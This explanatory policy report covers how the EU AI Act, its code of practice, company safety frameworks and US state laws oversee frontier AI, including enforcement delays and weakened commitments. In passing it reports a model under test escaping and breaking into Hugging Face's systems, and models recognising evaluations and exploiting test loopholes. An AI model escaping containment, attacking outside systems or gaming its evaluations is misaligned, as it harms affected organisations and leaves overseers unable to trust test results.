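An unnamed Commission official, giving Euronews the opposing argument, agreed that the AI Office would not enforce the Act during testing but said the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The purpose of the exemption supports this view. Legislators wanted to leave researchers alone while their work stayed in the laboratory, and a model that is breaking into another company's computers is no longer confined there.

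The wording of the Act is harder to reconcile with the Commission's argument. The companies will say that the Act's duties depend on a model being placed on the market, which is different from having an effect on it. The argument is also stronger against OpenAI than against Anthropic, because Hugging Face operates around the world and the break-in affected customers in the EU. The Commission was still investigating whether the incidents had affected any other organisations based in the EU.

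Stanciuc reports a broader theory from Bloomberg's sources, who said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. This would make the companies responsible for how they prepared their tests, whatever happened afterwards. The theory is hard to reconcile with the official's assurance about testing, and the Commission may not have settled on one argument yet.

The code is clearer than the Act on this point. Signatories, among them OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, explicitly including development before release, and to continue developing a model only if they considered its risks acceptable. But the Commission can fine a company only for breaching the Act. If the exemption applies, the promise about testing goes beyond the law, and breaking it may have no legal consequence.

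The AI Office could avoid much of this dispute by focusing on models already on sale. Under the code, a serious incident or near miss involving a similar model can oblige a company to update its model report and reconsider its safety framework. If a model under test escaped and attacked other organisations, the company has reason to ask whether its released models could do the same. The AI Office can then examine how the company answered that question without claiming power over the test itself. The Commission's November questions about changes to risk assessment would suit this approach.

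The companies could also object to the timing. The incidents took place before August 2, 2026, when the Commission gained the power to impose fines, although the duties already applied to new models. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could show that a failure continued after that date.

If Scannell is right, EU oversight has a serious gap. A developer's most capable model is usually one it has not released, and testers may run it with more freedom and fewer safeguards than the version customers would get. Before release, the EU would have to rely on voluntary commitments and other laws, which may still cover some incidents. Bot Mutiny reports that a nonprofit has sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law over the Hugging Face break-in, a claim OpenAI calls completely without merit. It also reports that the US Federal Trade Commission has demanded safety documents from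 both companies. But lawsuits mostly come after harm, whereas the AI Act is meant to make companies look for risks beforehand.

### Are companies that did not sign judged by the code?

A company that refuses to sign the code will find it hard to avoid comparison with it. In its guidelines of July 2025, the Commission suggested that such a company could compare its own measures with the code's. It also warned that the company might receive more requests for information, because the AI Office would know less about how it worked. Mätzler similarly concludes from the August requests that the AI Office expects companies either to have signed the code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way", so a company that refused to sign would still have to cover the same subjects.

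Virkkunen said that the Commission's requests asked about outside evaluators, which only the code requires. If the AI Office puts the same question to companies that did not sign, it is using the code as its checklist for all companies. Several Chinese firms received formal requests, and no major Chinese firm has signed the code. But the Commission has not published the letters, so it may have asked those firms only about copyright.

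CSET predicted something like this in July 2025, when it called the code a useful signal of how much rigour the Commission might expect from companies using other methods. The AI Office has practical reasons to work this way, because it has few specialists and an approved description of good practice, and reviewing a completely different system for each company would take much longer.

The comparison would become binding in effect if the AI Office rejected a company's own method for lacking something that only the code requires. The office has not publicly done so. Meta is the company most likely to test this, because it refused to sign and has the lawyers to defend a different approach. When Euractiv asked in August whether the Commission had contacted it, Meta did not immediately reply. xAI could also test this on a smaller scale, because it must find its own way to show compliance with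 copyright law.

Refusing to sign has so far had no visible consequences. Both companies facing possible investigations signed the full code, and the AI Office turned to them because of what their models did. A developer that did not sign and has had no public incident may have attracted less attention than either, whatever its safety practices.

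## Company safety frameworks that became law

The EU code requires developers of the most capable models to write a safety framework, but most of the large developers had already written one, either on their own initiative or under voluntary agreements with governments. California, New York and Illinois then passed laws requiring these frameworks. Lawmakers were adopting a standard that companies had drafted, whereas in the earlier cases companies reacted to a public body's draft. Since January 2026, California has been able to fine large developers that break their own frameworks.

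### Promises to the White House

In July 2023, seven companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, and protect their model weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy. They intended to keep these promises until regulations covered the same issues, but nobody set up a way to check whether they did.

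In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for evidence in what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each company separately and agreed on 76% of the scores. The whole team settled the rest. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%.

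Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, and eleven of the 16 scored zero. They did best on promises that suited their business or required no work. All 16 reported what their models could do, which also helps sell the models. Almost all scored full marks on labelling AI-generated images and audio, but half of the 16 had nothing to label because they make no such models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government.

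A zero in this study means the researchers found no public evidence, and only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. Companies also have good reason not to describe how they guard their weights. The 17% may therefore reflect secrecy as much as poor security, although OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each published enough to meet two of the three security indicators.

The scores also cannot show whether the commitments changed anything, because there are no earlier scores. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed in September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices were already closer to the commitments. If so, much of the apparent compliance comes from practices that companies had before they signed.

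### The Seoul summit and the first frameworks

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, companies made a more specific promise, to publish frontier safety frameworks. Like those the EU code later required, these frameworks set out which protections a company needs at each level of dangerous ability before it can continue. Anthropic had published its first framework in September 2023 and OpenAI followed that December, so the summit spread a practice that leading developers had already started.

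Twelve companies, including Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, kept their promise to publish a safety framework. Six others that made the promise, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had not published one when Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) compiled *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Alibaba and DeepSeek neither made the promise nor published a framework. Among the large American developers, though, publishing a framework was a de facto standard before any law required it.

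### What the frameworks commit companies to

A company can have a safety framework that commits it to very little. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from older high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave each company 0% to 100% on each criterion, with firm promises scoring higher than phrases such as "may consider". Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%.

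The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best practice of any of the 12 on every criterion.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score with every peer's best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governing the company's decisions | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

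Most of the companies explained fairly well who decides whether to release a model and on what basis. But all 12 scored below 25% on defining, in terms an outsider could verify, how much risk they would accept, and none promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference. On measures against losing control of a model, the median score was 6%, and companies mostly described research they hoped to do.

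These scores measure what each company's document contains, not how safe the company is. They do not reflect how careful its staff are or whether it follows the document. Anthropic's 34% does not mean that it controls a third of its risks, and the researchers deliberately chose a demanding benchmark that no AI company was likely to meet. xAI promised in its framework to share test results, then released Grok 4 without the usual report on them. A company could also earn marks for having a threshold even if it set the threshold so high that no model would ever cross it.

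The ranking also depends on the method. Stelling and colleagues placed Meta just above Google DeepMind, but AI Lab Watch, a project that also counts safety work outside the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The researchers disclosed that SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

### Three state laws

California's legislature first passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Its successor, SB 53, became law on September 29, 2025. In the opening findings, legislators wrote that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" frameworks "as an industry best practice", but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. The full text is in the AGORA database of AI laws as *California SB 53* (2025). New York's legislators used almost the same words in New York State Senate's *S.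 8828*, which amended the state's RAISE Act.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 29, 2025 | December 19, 2025; amended March 27, 2026 | July 6, 2026 |
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Who must have a framework | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Same | Same |
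| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if someone is in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |

California and New York define a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A frontier developer below the revenue limit still has to report incidents and publish basic information about each model.

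A large developer must publish a framework covering ten subjects, including its risk thresholds, its protections, its use of outside assessors and its security for unreleased model weights. Whenever it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and of any part outsiders played in them. It can redact trade secrets and security details if it explains why. These rules require more public disclosure than the EU code does.

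The laws focus on catastrophic risk. California and New York define this as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

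Both laws also cover models that a company uses only internally. The framework must address the risks of internal use, and the company must send the state a confidential summary of its assessments, normally every three months. Lawyers still dispute how far the EU's AI Act applies before release, so the two states' rules are clearer on this point.

Incident reporting is narrower, because most reportable categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face would probably not have qualified, since there is no sign that it hurt anyone or caused damage on that scale. It might have counted if the model had deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. The EU code, by contrast, lists serious cybersecurity breaches as a separate category.

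### How the bills changed before they passed

SB 53 became much weaker in the legislature. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists changes that legislators made "to address opposition concerns". They removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. An earlier draft, included in the version history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), required companies to describe their testing procedures "in specific detail", but the final law only requires a company to describe how it "approaches" each subject.

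Anthropic supported the bill, while two business groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it. Anthropic already published a framework, so it would have had to change less than a competitor without one. A company in that position can gain from a law that requires its competitors to publish one too, as in the worked example at the start.

New York's legislature passed its own bill in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity" and agreed with legislators to align the bill with California's law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The amendments replaced much of its text with California's but kept several of New York's provisions (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE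 Act)*, 2026).

The final New York law is still stricter than California's. A framework must describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each subject, and the deadline for reporting incidents is much shorter. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services and pay a share of the office's costs. The department can write further rules. It already supervises banks and insurers, so developers can expect a continuing relationship with it, which gives them a reason to follow guidance.

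Illinois's law is the first to require an annual audit of the kind California had dropped, and this audit has "no analog in California or New York law", according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Companies must report incidents to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

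Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, Capitol News Illinois, 2026). A developer is unlikely to write a separate framework for each state, so it will tend to follow the strictest requirement everywhere. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the result "a de facto national compliance standard".

That standard might not last, because in December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Illinois still passed its law seven months later, but the order gives companies a reason to doubt that the state rules will survive, and therefore to delay expensive changes.

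### Why a vague promise is safer

California and New York can each fine a large developer for not following its own safety framework. This makes a voluntary promise legally binding, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less.

Suppose one company writes that it will not release a model scoring above 60% on a test of biological weapons knowledge until outside experts have tested its safeguards. A competitor writes that it "may consider additional safeguards as appropriate". Both then release models that score 65% without outside testing. The attorney general has a strong case against the first company and hardly any against the second, although they behaved identically. The first company's lawyers will probably suggest softer wording in the next edition of its framework.

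The $1 million fine is too small to explain this incentive by itself, since it is 0.2% of a year's revenue for even the smallest company covered. But an official finding that a company broke its own safety rules would embarrass the company and could help people suing it. A company can remove most of that risk at no cost by changing "will" to "may" in its rules.

Some frameworks became vaguer shortly before SB 53 passed. In August 2025, xAI replaced "would" with "may" throughout its framework and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. It also removed specific thresholds that had been in its draft. Grok 4, released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks.

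The third version of Google DeepMind's safety framework, published that September, replaced a measurable threshold for AI-driven research, such as doubling the rate of progress, with the phrase "substantially accelerating". It also stopped naming the committees responsible for safety decisions and referred only to an "appropriate governance function".

The timing is consistent with the incentive, but it is weak evidence that the bill caused these changes, because both companies also faced strong competition and the EU's duties had just taken effect. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for either set of changes, and added that a company can simplify a public document while improving what it does internally.

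The laws somewhat limit how vague a framework can be. A company has to address all ten subjects and cannot make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about how it follows its framework. New York's requirement for detail may also help, if the Department of Financial Services enforces it. But according to the California committee's analysis, SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards", so a company can satisfy the law with a framework that commits it to very little.

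### The case for letting companies write first

A legislature could write firmer commitments into law itself. The main argument against this is that nobody knows enough yet. A law passed in 2023 might have fixed a test that soon became obsolete, or required a safeguard that turned out not to work. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes this as an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early can entrench ineffective measures and waiting can leave society exposed to serious harm.

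Letting companies write safety frameworks first produces some of the missing evidence, because they try different thresholds and procedures and others can see which are practical. Once one company commits to outside audits, its competitors find it harder to argue that audits are impossible. Companies can also revise a framework in weeks, whereas Ofcom took almost 11 months to finalise a single measure on intimate images.

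SaferAI's figures suggest that this argument is much stronger for some parts of a framework than for others. A company that adopted every peer's best practice would still score only 39% on risk analysis. Companies do not seem to have good methods for estimating how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe, so a detailed legal rule would largely be a guess. The same company would score 75% on governance, where the median company scores 20%. Banks and nuclear operators have had risk officers, internal audits and board committees for decades, and at least one AI company has adopted a version of most of these.

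Lawmakers could therefore have required much more on governance without guessing. SB 53 instead requires companies to describe their own "internal governance practices". Edelman found something similar in employment law, where employers' procedures came to define compliance. In California, however, legislators said openly that they were building on industry practice, and they asked the state's Department of Technology to recommend every year how to update the law's main definitions.

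### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the framework with the highest score, also contained one of the best-known promises. Anthropic had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. If the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would have to pause. In February 2026, it released a third version of the policy without the unilateral commitments to pause.

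Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued with weaker protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could become less safe. The previous version of its framework already had a marginal-risk clause based on a milder form of this reasoning, similar to the clauses the AI Office later discussed with signatories. Unlike xAI and Google DeepMind, Anthropic explained its changes publicly and at length.

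According to Stelling and colleagues, researchers were already concerned that marginal-risk clauses could weaken standards across the industry, because one company's lower standards become the baseline for the others. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that Anthropic helped to found, had pointed out the opposite risk in 2025: fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its competitors went ahead with weaker safeguards.

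Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023, though it may well be right that they would not have stopped. A commitment to pause matters most when pausing would put the company at a disadvantage, and a company that withdraws the commitment because others will not follow has shown that the public could not rely on it. Anthropic's argument is also a good case for a law that would make every developer pause under the same conditions, which none of the three state laws does.

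The revision came less than two months after SB 53 took effect, but the promise to pause may never have been legally binding. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Stelling and colleagues considered less comprehensive than the policy. If this is the framework that California law requires Anthropic to follow, the company could weaken the policy without changing its legal duties. But the law defines a framework broadly, so a court might count both documents.

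Even if the policy did count, SB 53 would not have stopped the change. A company that materially alters its framework only has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It could apparently raise a threshold on March 1, release a model on March 2 and explain the new threshold on March 31, although it would have to publish a summary of the model's risk assessment by the day of release. New York's law has the same 30-day rule and will apply to whatever frameworks companies have in January 2027, even if they have weakened them by then.

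### What companies changed as the laws approached

Anthropic published its compliance framework in the month before SB 53 took effect, which is the clearest sign of a company preparing for the law. But such preparation may not change how a company works, since a new legal document can exist alongside a more ambitious voluntary one.

According to Bengio and colleagues, 12 companies published or updated frameworks during 2025. Some may have been preparing for California's SB 53, but companies also had the Seoul commitments and the EU code to follow, so the count can't be attributed to any one of these. SB 53 lets a company include its report on a new model in the system card, which most large developers already published at release, so the law required little new paperwork from them.

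The law is more likely to affect companies that had fallen behind common practice. When xAI released Grok 4 without a report in July 2025, it broke only its own promise. Since January 2026, large developers have risked a fine for doing the same. California will start publishing anonymised yearly incident summaries in 2027 and New York in 2028, which should give outsiders some idea of how often companies report incidents.

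New York had opened registration for large developers by November 2026, before its law applied. To register, a company mainly tells the state its addresses, owners and contacts, so registration is poor evidence of safer practice.

Illinois's audits could require more preparation. They also have a precedent in company practice. G42 promised annual external audits of whether it followed its framework. Anthropic's earlier policy promised outside reviews about once a year, limited to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

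Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that publication cannot replace such checks, because companies have legitimate reasons to keep many details secret and outsiders have good reason to distrust companies that check their own work. Of the four levels of audit they describe, the best current practice reaches only the lowest, and the top two are not yet feasible. Some of the paper's authors work for organisations that test AI models, so they have an interest in more auditing, but they openly acknowledge how immature it is. California's abandoned audit requirement would not have taken effect until 2030, to give the industry time to grow, according to an earlier analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Illinois gave the industry about 18 months to prepare.

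Audits may also strengthen companies' incentive to write vague frameworks. If a framework says the company "will" test its safeguards, an auditor can check whether it did, but if the framework says "may", the company passes either way. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to judge companies against industry best practice as well as their own policies, which would make vague wording less useful. A company that expects to be audited only against its own commitments has until January 2028 to decide how many of them to keep in its framework.

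## How long the gap lasts, and what that means for overseeing frontier AI

A code for AI can fall behind the technology before a regulator has the power to enforce it. How far it falls behind depends on how long the gap lasts and which step takes the most time. The table gives the dates for the main codes and laws discussed so far. A dash means no date is established.

| Code or law | First draft | Final text | Duties apply | Powers apply | First formal step | First fine | Months from draft to powers |
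|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, illegal content | Nov 9, 2023 | Dec 16, 2024 | Mar 17, 2025 | Mar 17, 2025 | Mar 17, 2025 | Oct 2025 | 16.3 |
| Ofcom, protection of children | May 2024 | Apr 2025 | Jul 25, 2025 | Jul 25, 2025 | By Dec 2025 | Dec 2025 | 14 |
| Ofcom, intimate images | Jun 30, 2025 | May 18, 2026 | Mar 17, 2025 | Mar 17, 2025 | Sep 9, 2026 | — | None (15 to the measure's start) |
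| ICO, children's data | Apr 2019 | Jan 2020 | May 2018 | May 2018 | Dec 2024 | Feb 2026 | None (about 29 to the end of the transition) |
| UK connected devices | Mar 2018 | Oct 2018 | Apr 29, 2024 | Apr 29, 2024 | — | — | About 73 |
| UK AI cyber security | May 2024 | Jan 2025 | No date set | No date set | — | — | 31 so far |
| FCA, Consumer Duty | Dec 2021 | Jul 2022 | Jul 31, 2023 | Jul 31, 2023 | Jul 31, 2023 | — | Almost 20 |
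| US leveraged lending | Mar 2012 | Mar 2013 | Before 2012 | Before 2012 | — | — | None |
| EU general-purpose AI | Nov 14, 2024 | Jul 10, 2025 | Aug 2, 2025 | Aug 2, 2026 | Aug 24, 2026 | None yet | 20.6 |
| California SB 53 | Bill | Sep 29, 2025 | Jan 1, 2026 | Jan 1, 2026 | — | — | 3 from signing |
| New York RAISE Act | Bill | Dec 19, 2025 (amended Mar 27, 2026) | Jan 1, 2027 | Jan 1, 2027 | Not yet | Not yet | 12 from signing |
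| Illinois SB 315 | Bill | Jul 6, 2026 | Jan 1, 2027 | Jan 1, 2027 | Not yet | Not yet | 6 from signing (18 for frameworks and audits) |

For the state laws, the period in the last column starts at the governor's signature because the bills changed so much before then. The ICO's last two dates concern conduct after its transition period ended in September 2021.

When a regulator's draft already had a legal basis at publication, firms had 14 to 21 months before they could be fined. Makers of connected devices had six years, because Parliament legislated only after the government had tried a voluntary code.

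The EU's drafters took just under eight months to finish their code, compared with Ofcom's 13. But Ofcom could penalise firms three months after its final decision, while the Commission had to wait almost 13 months after the final code. More than half of the 20.6 months between the EU's first draft and the start of its enforcement powers was the grace year that legislators had written into the Act, so faster drafting would have saved little time. The Commission sent its first formal requests about 21 months after the first draft.

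California's three-month gap understates the delay, because its legislators adopted a standard that companies had been writing since Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, about 27 months before the state could fine anyone. Fines also take time after a regulator gains the power to impose them. Ofcom imposed its first after about seven months, and the ICO took 53 months from the end of its transition period.

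### Twenty months of new models

Three of the leading developers each replaced their best models several times during the EU's gap. These are some of their main releases.

| Stage of the EU code | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first draft | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | o1-preview |
| First draft to final text | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 | Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro | o1, o3 |
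| Final text to powers | Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5 | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5, GPT-5.2 |

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, five days after the duties began and almost a year before the Commission could fine anyone for breaching them.

One measure of how much the models improved is the length of the programming tasks that AI agents can reliably complete, judged by how long a human programmer would need. Bengio and colleagues put this at about half an hour for some tasks in February 2026, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. If the length tripled every year, it would have grown more than sixfold over the EU's 20.6-month gap. This is a rough extrapolation from two points, and it probably understates the change because the second point predates Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

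Programming speed is also only loosely related to danger. A more direct concern is that the code relies heavily on model testing, which became less reliable in the same period. Bengio and colleagues report that models more often recognised when they were being tested and exploited loopholes in evaluations, so developers could miss dangerous abilities before release. A company that followed the code exactly in 2026 might therefore have learned less about its model than the drafters expected in 2025.

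### What the July 2025 text foresaw

A code can remain useful even as the technology changes quickly, if its drafters guessed the direction of change correctly. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) examines how well the AI Act and the code deal with AI agents, which spread widely only after legislators had agreed on the Act.

The code's drafters anticipated a good deal. Their compulsory list of risks includes loss of control and cyberattacks. Companies must test a model with the tools it would have as part of a larger system, and the tests should be open-ended enough to reveal unexpected behaviour. The drafters also told companies to consider whether a model could evade human oversight, keep learning after release or collude with other AI systems.

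The code gives companies much less guidance on handling these risks. Gardhouse and colleagues found no specific measures for controlling agents, such as oversight protocols or emergency stops built into the model. The drafters listed some ways to make groups of agents safer, including methods for identifying the agents, but each company decides whether to use them. Many common safeguards work best against a single harmful request and are less useful against an agent that gradually adopts a bad strategy over hundreds of steps.

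In one of the paper's examples, Anthropic had Claude run a small office shop as an experiment. Anthropic published the results on June 27, 2025, 13 days before the final code was published. Claude sold novelty metal cubes below cost, gave staff large discounts when they asked, and once offered to deliver products in person wearing a blue blazer. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices but lost over $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*, where it gave away a PlayStation 5. A company following the code would have run this kind of long test before release. But Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that any tester could have predicted the tricks customers used. Outside evaluations at fixed times can also miss misuse that builds up slowly.

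It is less clear that drafters working a year later could have filled these gaps. An emergency stop is useful only if somebody can specify in advance what should trigger it. Reversing an agent's actions requires a safe earlier state to return to, and there may be none after the agent has sent money or published a file. The code lacks some measures because nobody yet knows how to implement them well.

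### Is the gap worth having?

The best argument for the gap is that regulators need it as much as companies do. The AI Office set up its taskforce of signatories only on February 2, 2026, halfway through the grace year, according to *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026). The 60-member Scientific Panel had only recently held its first meeting when enforcement began, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). National authorities, which enforce other parts of the Act, were further behind. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had notified the Commission of their contact points (高, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, 2026). If the AI Office had been able to impose fines in August 2025, it would have had little support for doing so.

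Supporters also expect to learn from the gap. Prović (2025) suggested in *From Code to Compliance* that companies' risk assessments and incident logs could become a first empirical record of how frontier developers govern themselves. Prović works for the AI Office and so has an interest in the code's success, but the prediction is reasonable. Most of this record is confidential, however, so other governments and researchers can learn from it only if the AI Office publishes its findings.

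The claim that a gap makes early compliance easier is weaker. A company can spread the work over more months, but a long grace period also gives it less reason to start, and the missing training-data summaries suggest that some developers waited.

Critics of the gap point to two incidents that occurred during it. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that attackers, most likely a group sponsored by the Chinese state, had used Claude-based agents for cyber-espionage. The break-in at Hugging Face followed in July 2026, days before the Commission could fine model providers. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies in Europe, called the timing "an uncomfortable coincidence" and complained that Europe's response had been silence (Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Brando Benifei, who steered the AI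 Act through the European Parliament, said the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post.

An earlier power to fine probably wouldn't have prevented either incident. Criminals and spies don't care whether the developer is liable, and OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to keep its models from attacking another company but still failed. Benifei's complaint is more persuasive, because a regulator that relies on blog posts to learn about incidents won't know about the ones companies don't write about.

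An early text may also fix practices that soon look outdated. The drafters tried to avoid this by using open terms such as "state of the art", which do not go out of date, but Gardhouse and colleagues warn that such terms make enforcement harder. So far, the code has aged better than the Act it supports, because the code clearly covers development before release and the Act may not. The code could still become outdated, but in 2025–26 the older, vaguer Act caused more trouble.

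### The digital omnibus

A gap can also grow after lawmakers have set its end date. In June 2025, a technology trade association told the Commission that the August deadline for general-purpose AI was too soon because the code was still missing (IAPP's *Support for AI Act pause grows but parameters still unclear*). On July 3, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including ASML, Philips, Siemens and Mistral, asked for a two-year "clock-stop" on the Act (Kroet, 2025, *Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act*). The late code was among their complaints (The Decoder's *No grace period, no pause*, 2025). Mistral signed the code within two weeks of asking for the delay, so a company can evidently shape a rule and prepare for it at the same time.

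Consumer and digital rights groups urged the Commission to hold firm. Their letter said there was no credible evidence that simplifying the rules in this way was necessary or would work (Euronews, 2025). At first the Commission declined to offer a general grace period (Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*). Less than five months later, on November 19, it proposed a "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws that would delay the rules for high-risk AI systems. These include systems used in sensitive areas such as hiring, education and policing, and those used as safety components in products.

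The Commission proposed to link the delay to the availability of supporting measures such as technical standards, as Slaughter and May's *AI Act changes* describes. Lawmakers replaced this with fixed dates, which are easier to plan for:

- Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems will apply from December 2, 2027, 16 months later than planned.
- Rules for high-risk systems built into products, such as medical devices, will apply from August 2, 2028.
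- Companies whose AI image, audio, video or text generators were already on the market had until December 2, 2026 to add machine-readable marks to the output.
- Member states have until August 2, 2027 to set up "sandboxes", in which companies can test AI under supervision.

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than six and a half years before its rules will apply to companies selling stand-alone high-risk systems. The dates come from EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

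The omnibus did not change the duties and penalties for general-purpose models, and it widened the AI Office's powers to cover some products that model developers build themselves. It also banned AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent. The package was therefore not a retreat in every respect.

Late texts caused much of the delay. European standards bodies expected to finish the standards for high-risk systems only in the last quarter of 2026, after the rules were due to apply. The Commission also missed its legal deadline of February 2, 2026 for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, and published a draft that May. Under the Online Safety Act, a slow regulator would have postponed the duty automatically, whereas slow drafting in the EU gave companies a good argument for asking lawmakers to postpone the high-risk rules. Most members of the committee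 writing the EU standards come from industry. There is no sign that they slowed the work, but their employers had little reason to want it finished early.

### How postponement treats firms that prepared

Parliament approved the omnibus on June 16, 2026, by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions (Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*). It entered into force on July 27, six days before the original deadline. For the eight months before that, companies had to decide whether to prepare for August 2026 or count on a delay that was not yet law, and those that counted on the delay were right.

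Companies that prepared early did not waste all their work. White & Case notes that the extra time does not materially reduce what companies have to do. But these companies paid for compliance first, and their competitors can now spread the cost over another 16 months and copy whatever worked. Some early work also needs to be redone, because the omnibus changed the rules as well as the dates. Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* advises companies to reassess their current AI projects.

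Postponement also affects how companies treat the next deadline. In the earlier worked example, a measure costs £10 million, and a firm that waits pays an extra £6 million in rushed work and expected penalties if the measure survives. Acting early is cheaper if the measure's chance of surviving, *q*, exceeds 0.625. Now suppose the firm sees a probability *p* of a postponement long enough to avoid the extra £6 million. Acting early is cheaper only if

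10 < *q*(10 + 6(1 − *p*)).

At *p* = 0.5, the threshold rises to about 0.77. If a regulator has postponed once, firms may therefore wait for near certainty the next time.

A more serious problem is that, under Article 111 of the Act, a high-risk system that reaches the market before the rules apply does not have to comply unless the company later changes it significantly, although systems for public authorities face a later deadline. In *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026), Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, gives the example of hiring software, which "may remain outside the AI Act indefinitely" if a company starts selling it before December 2, 2027. A company that spends a year making its software comply before launch could therefore compete with one that launched early and never has to comply.

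Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, thinks this encourages companies to rush the riskiest systems to market, because those carry the most obligations. It is too early to say whether they will. Many companies update their software often enough to risk making a significant change, and large customers may insist on compliance anyway. Developers of general-purpose models have no such incentive, because they must bring older models into compliance by August 2027. Lawmakers could have set a similar deadline for older high-risk systems, giving companies more time without a permanent exemption.

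### What would have helped in 2025–26

Giving the AI Office its information powers from the first day would probably have made the most difference. All of the office's powers began on August 2, 2026, but a company has far less at stake in a demand for documents than in a fine. Legislators could have let the office demand documents a year earlier and kept the grace period for its other powers.

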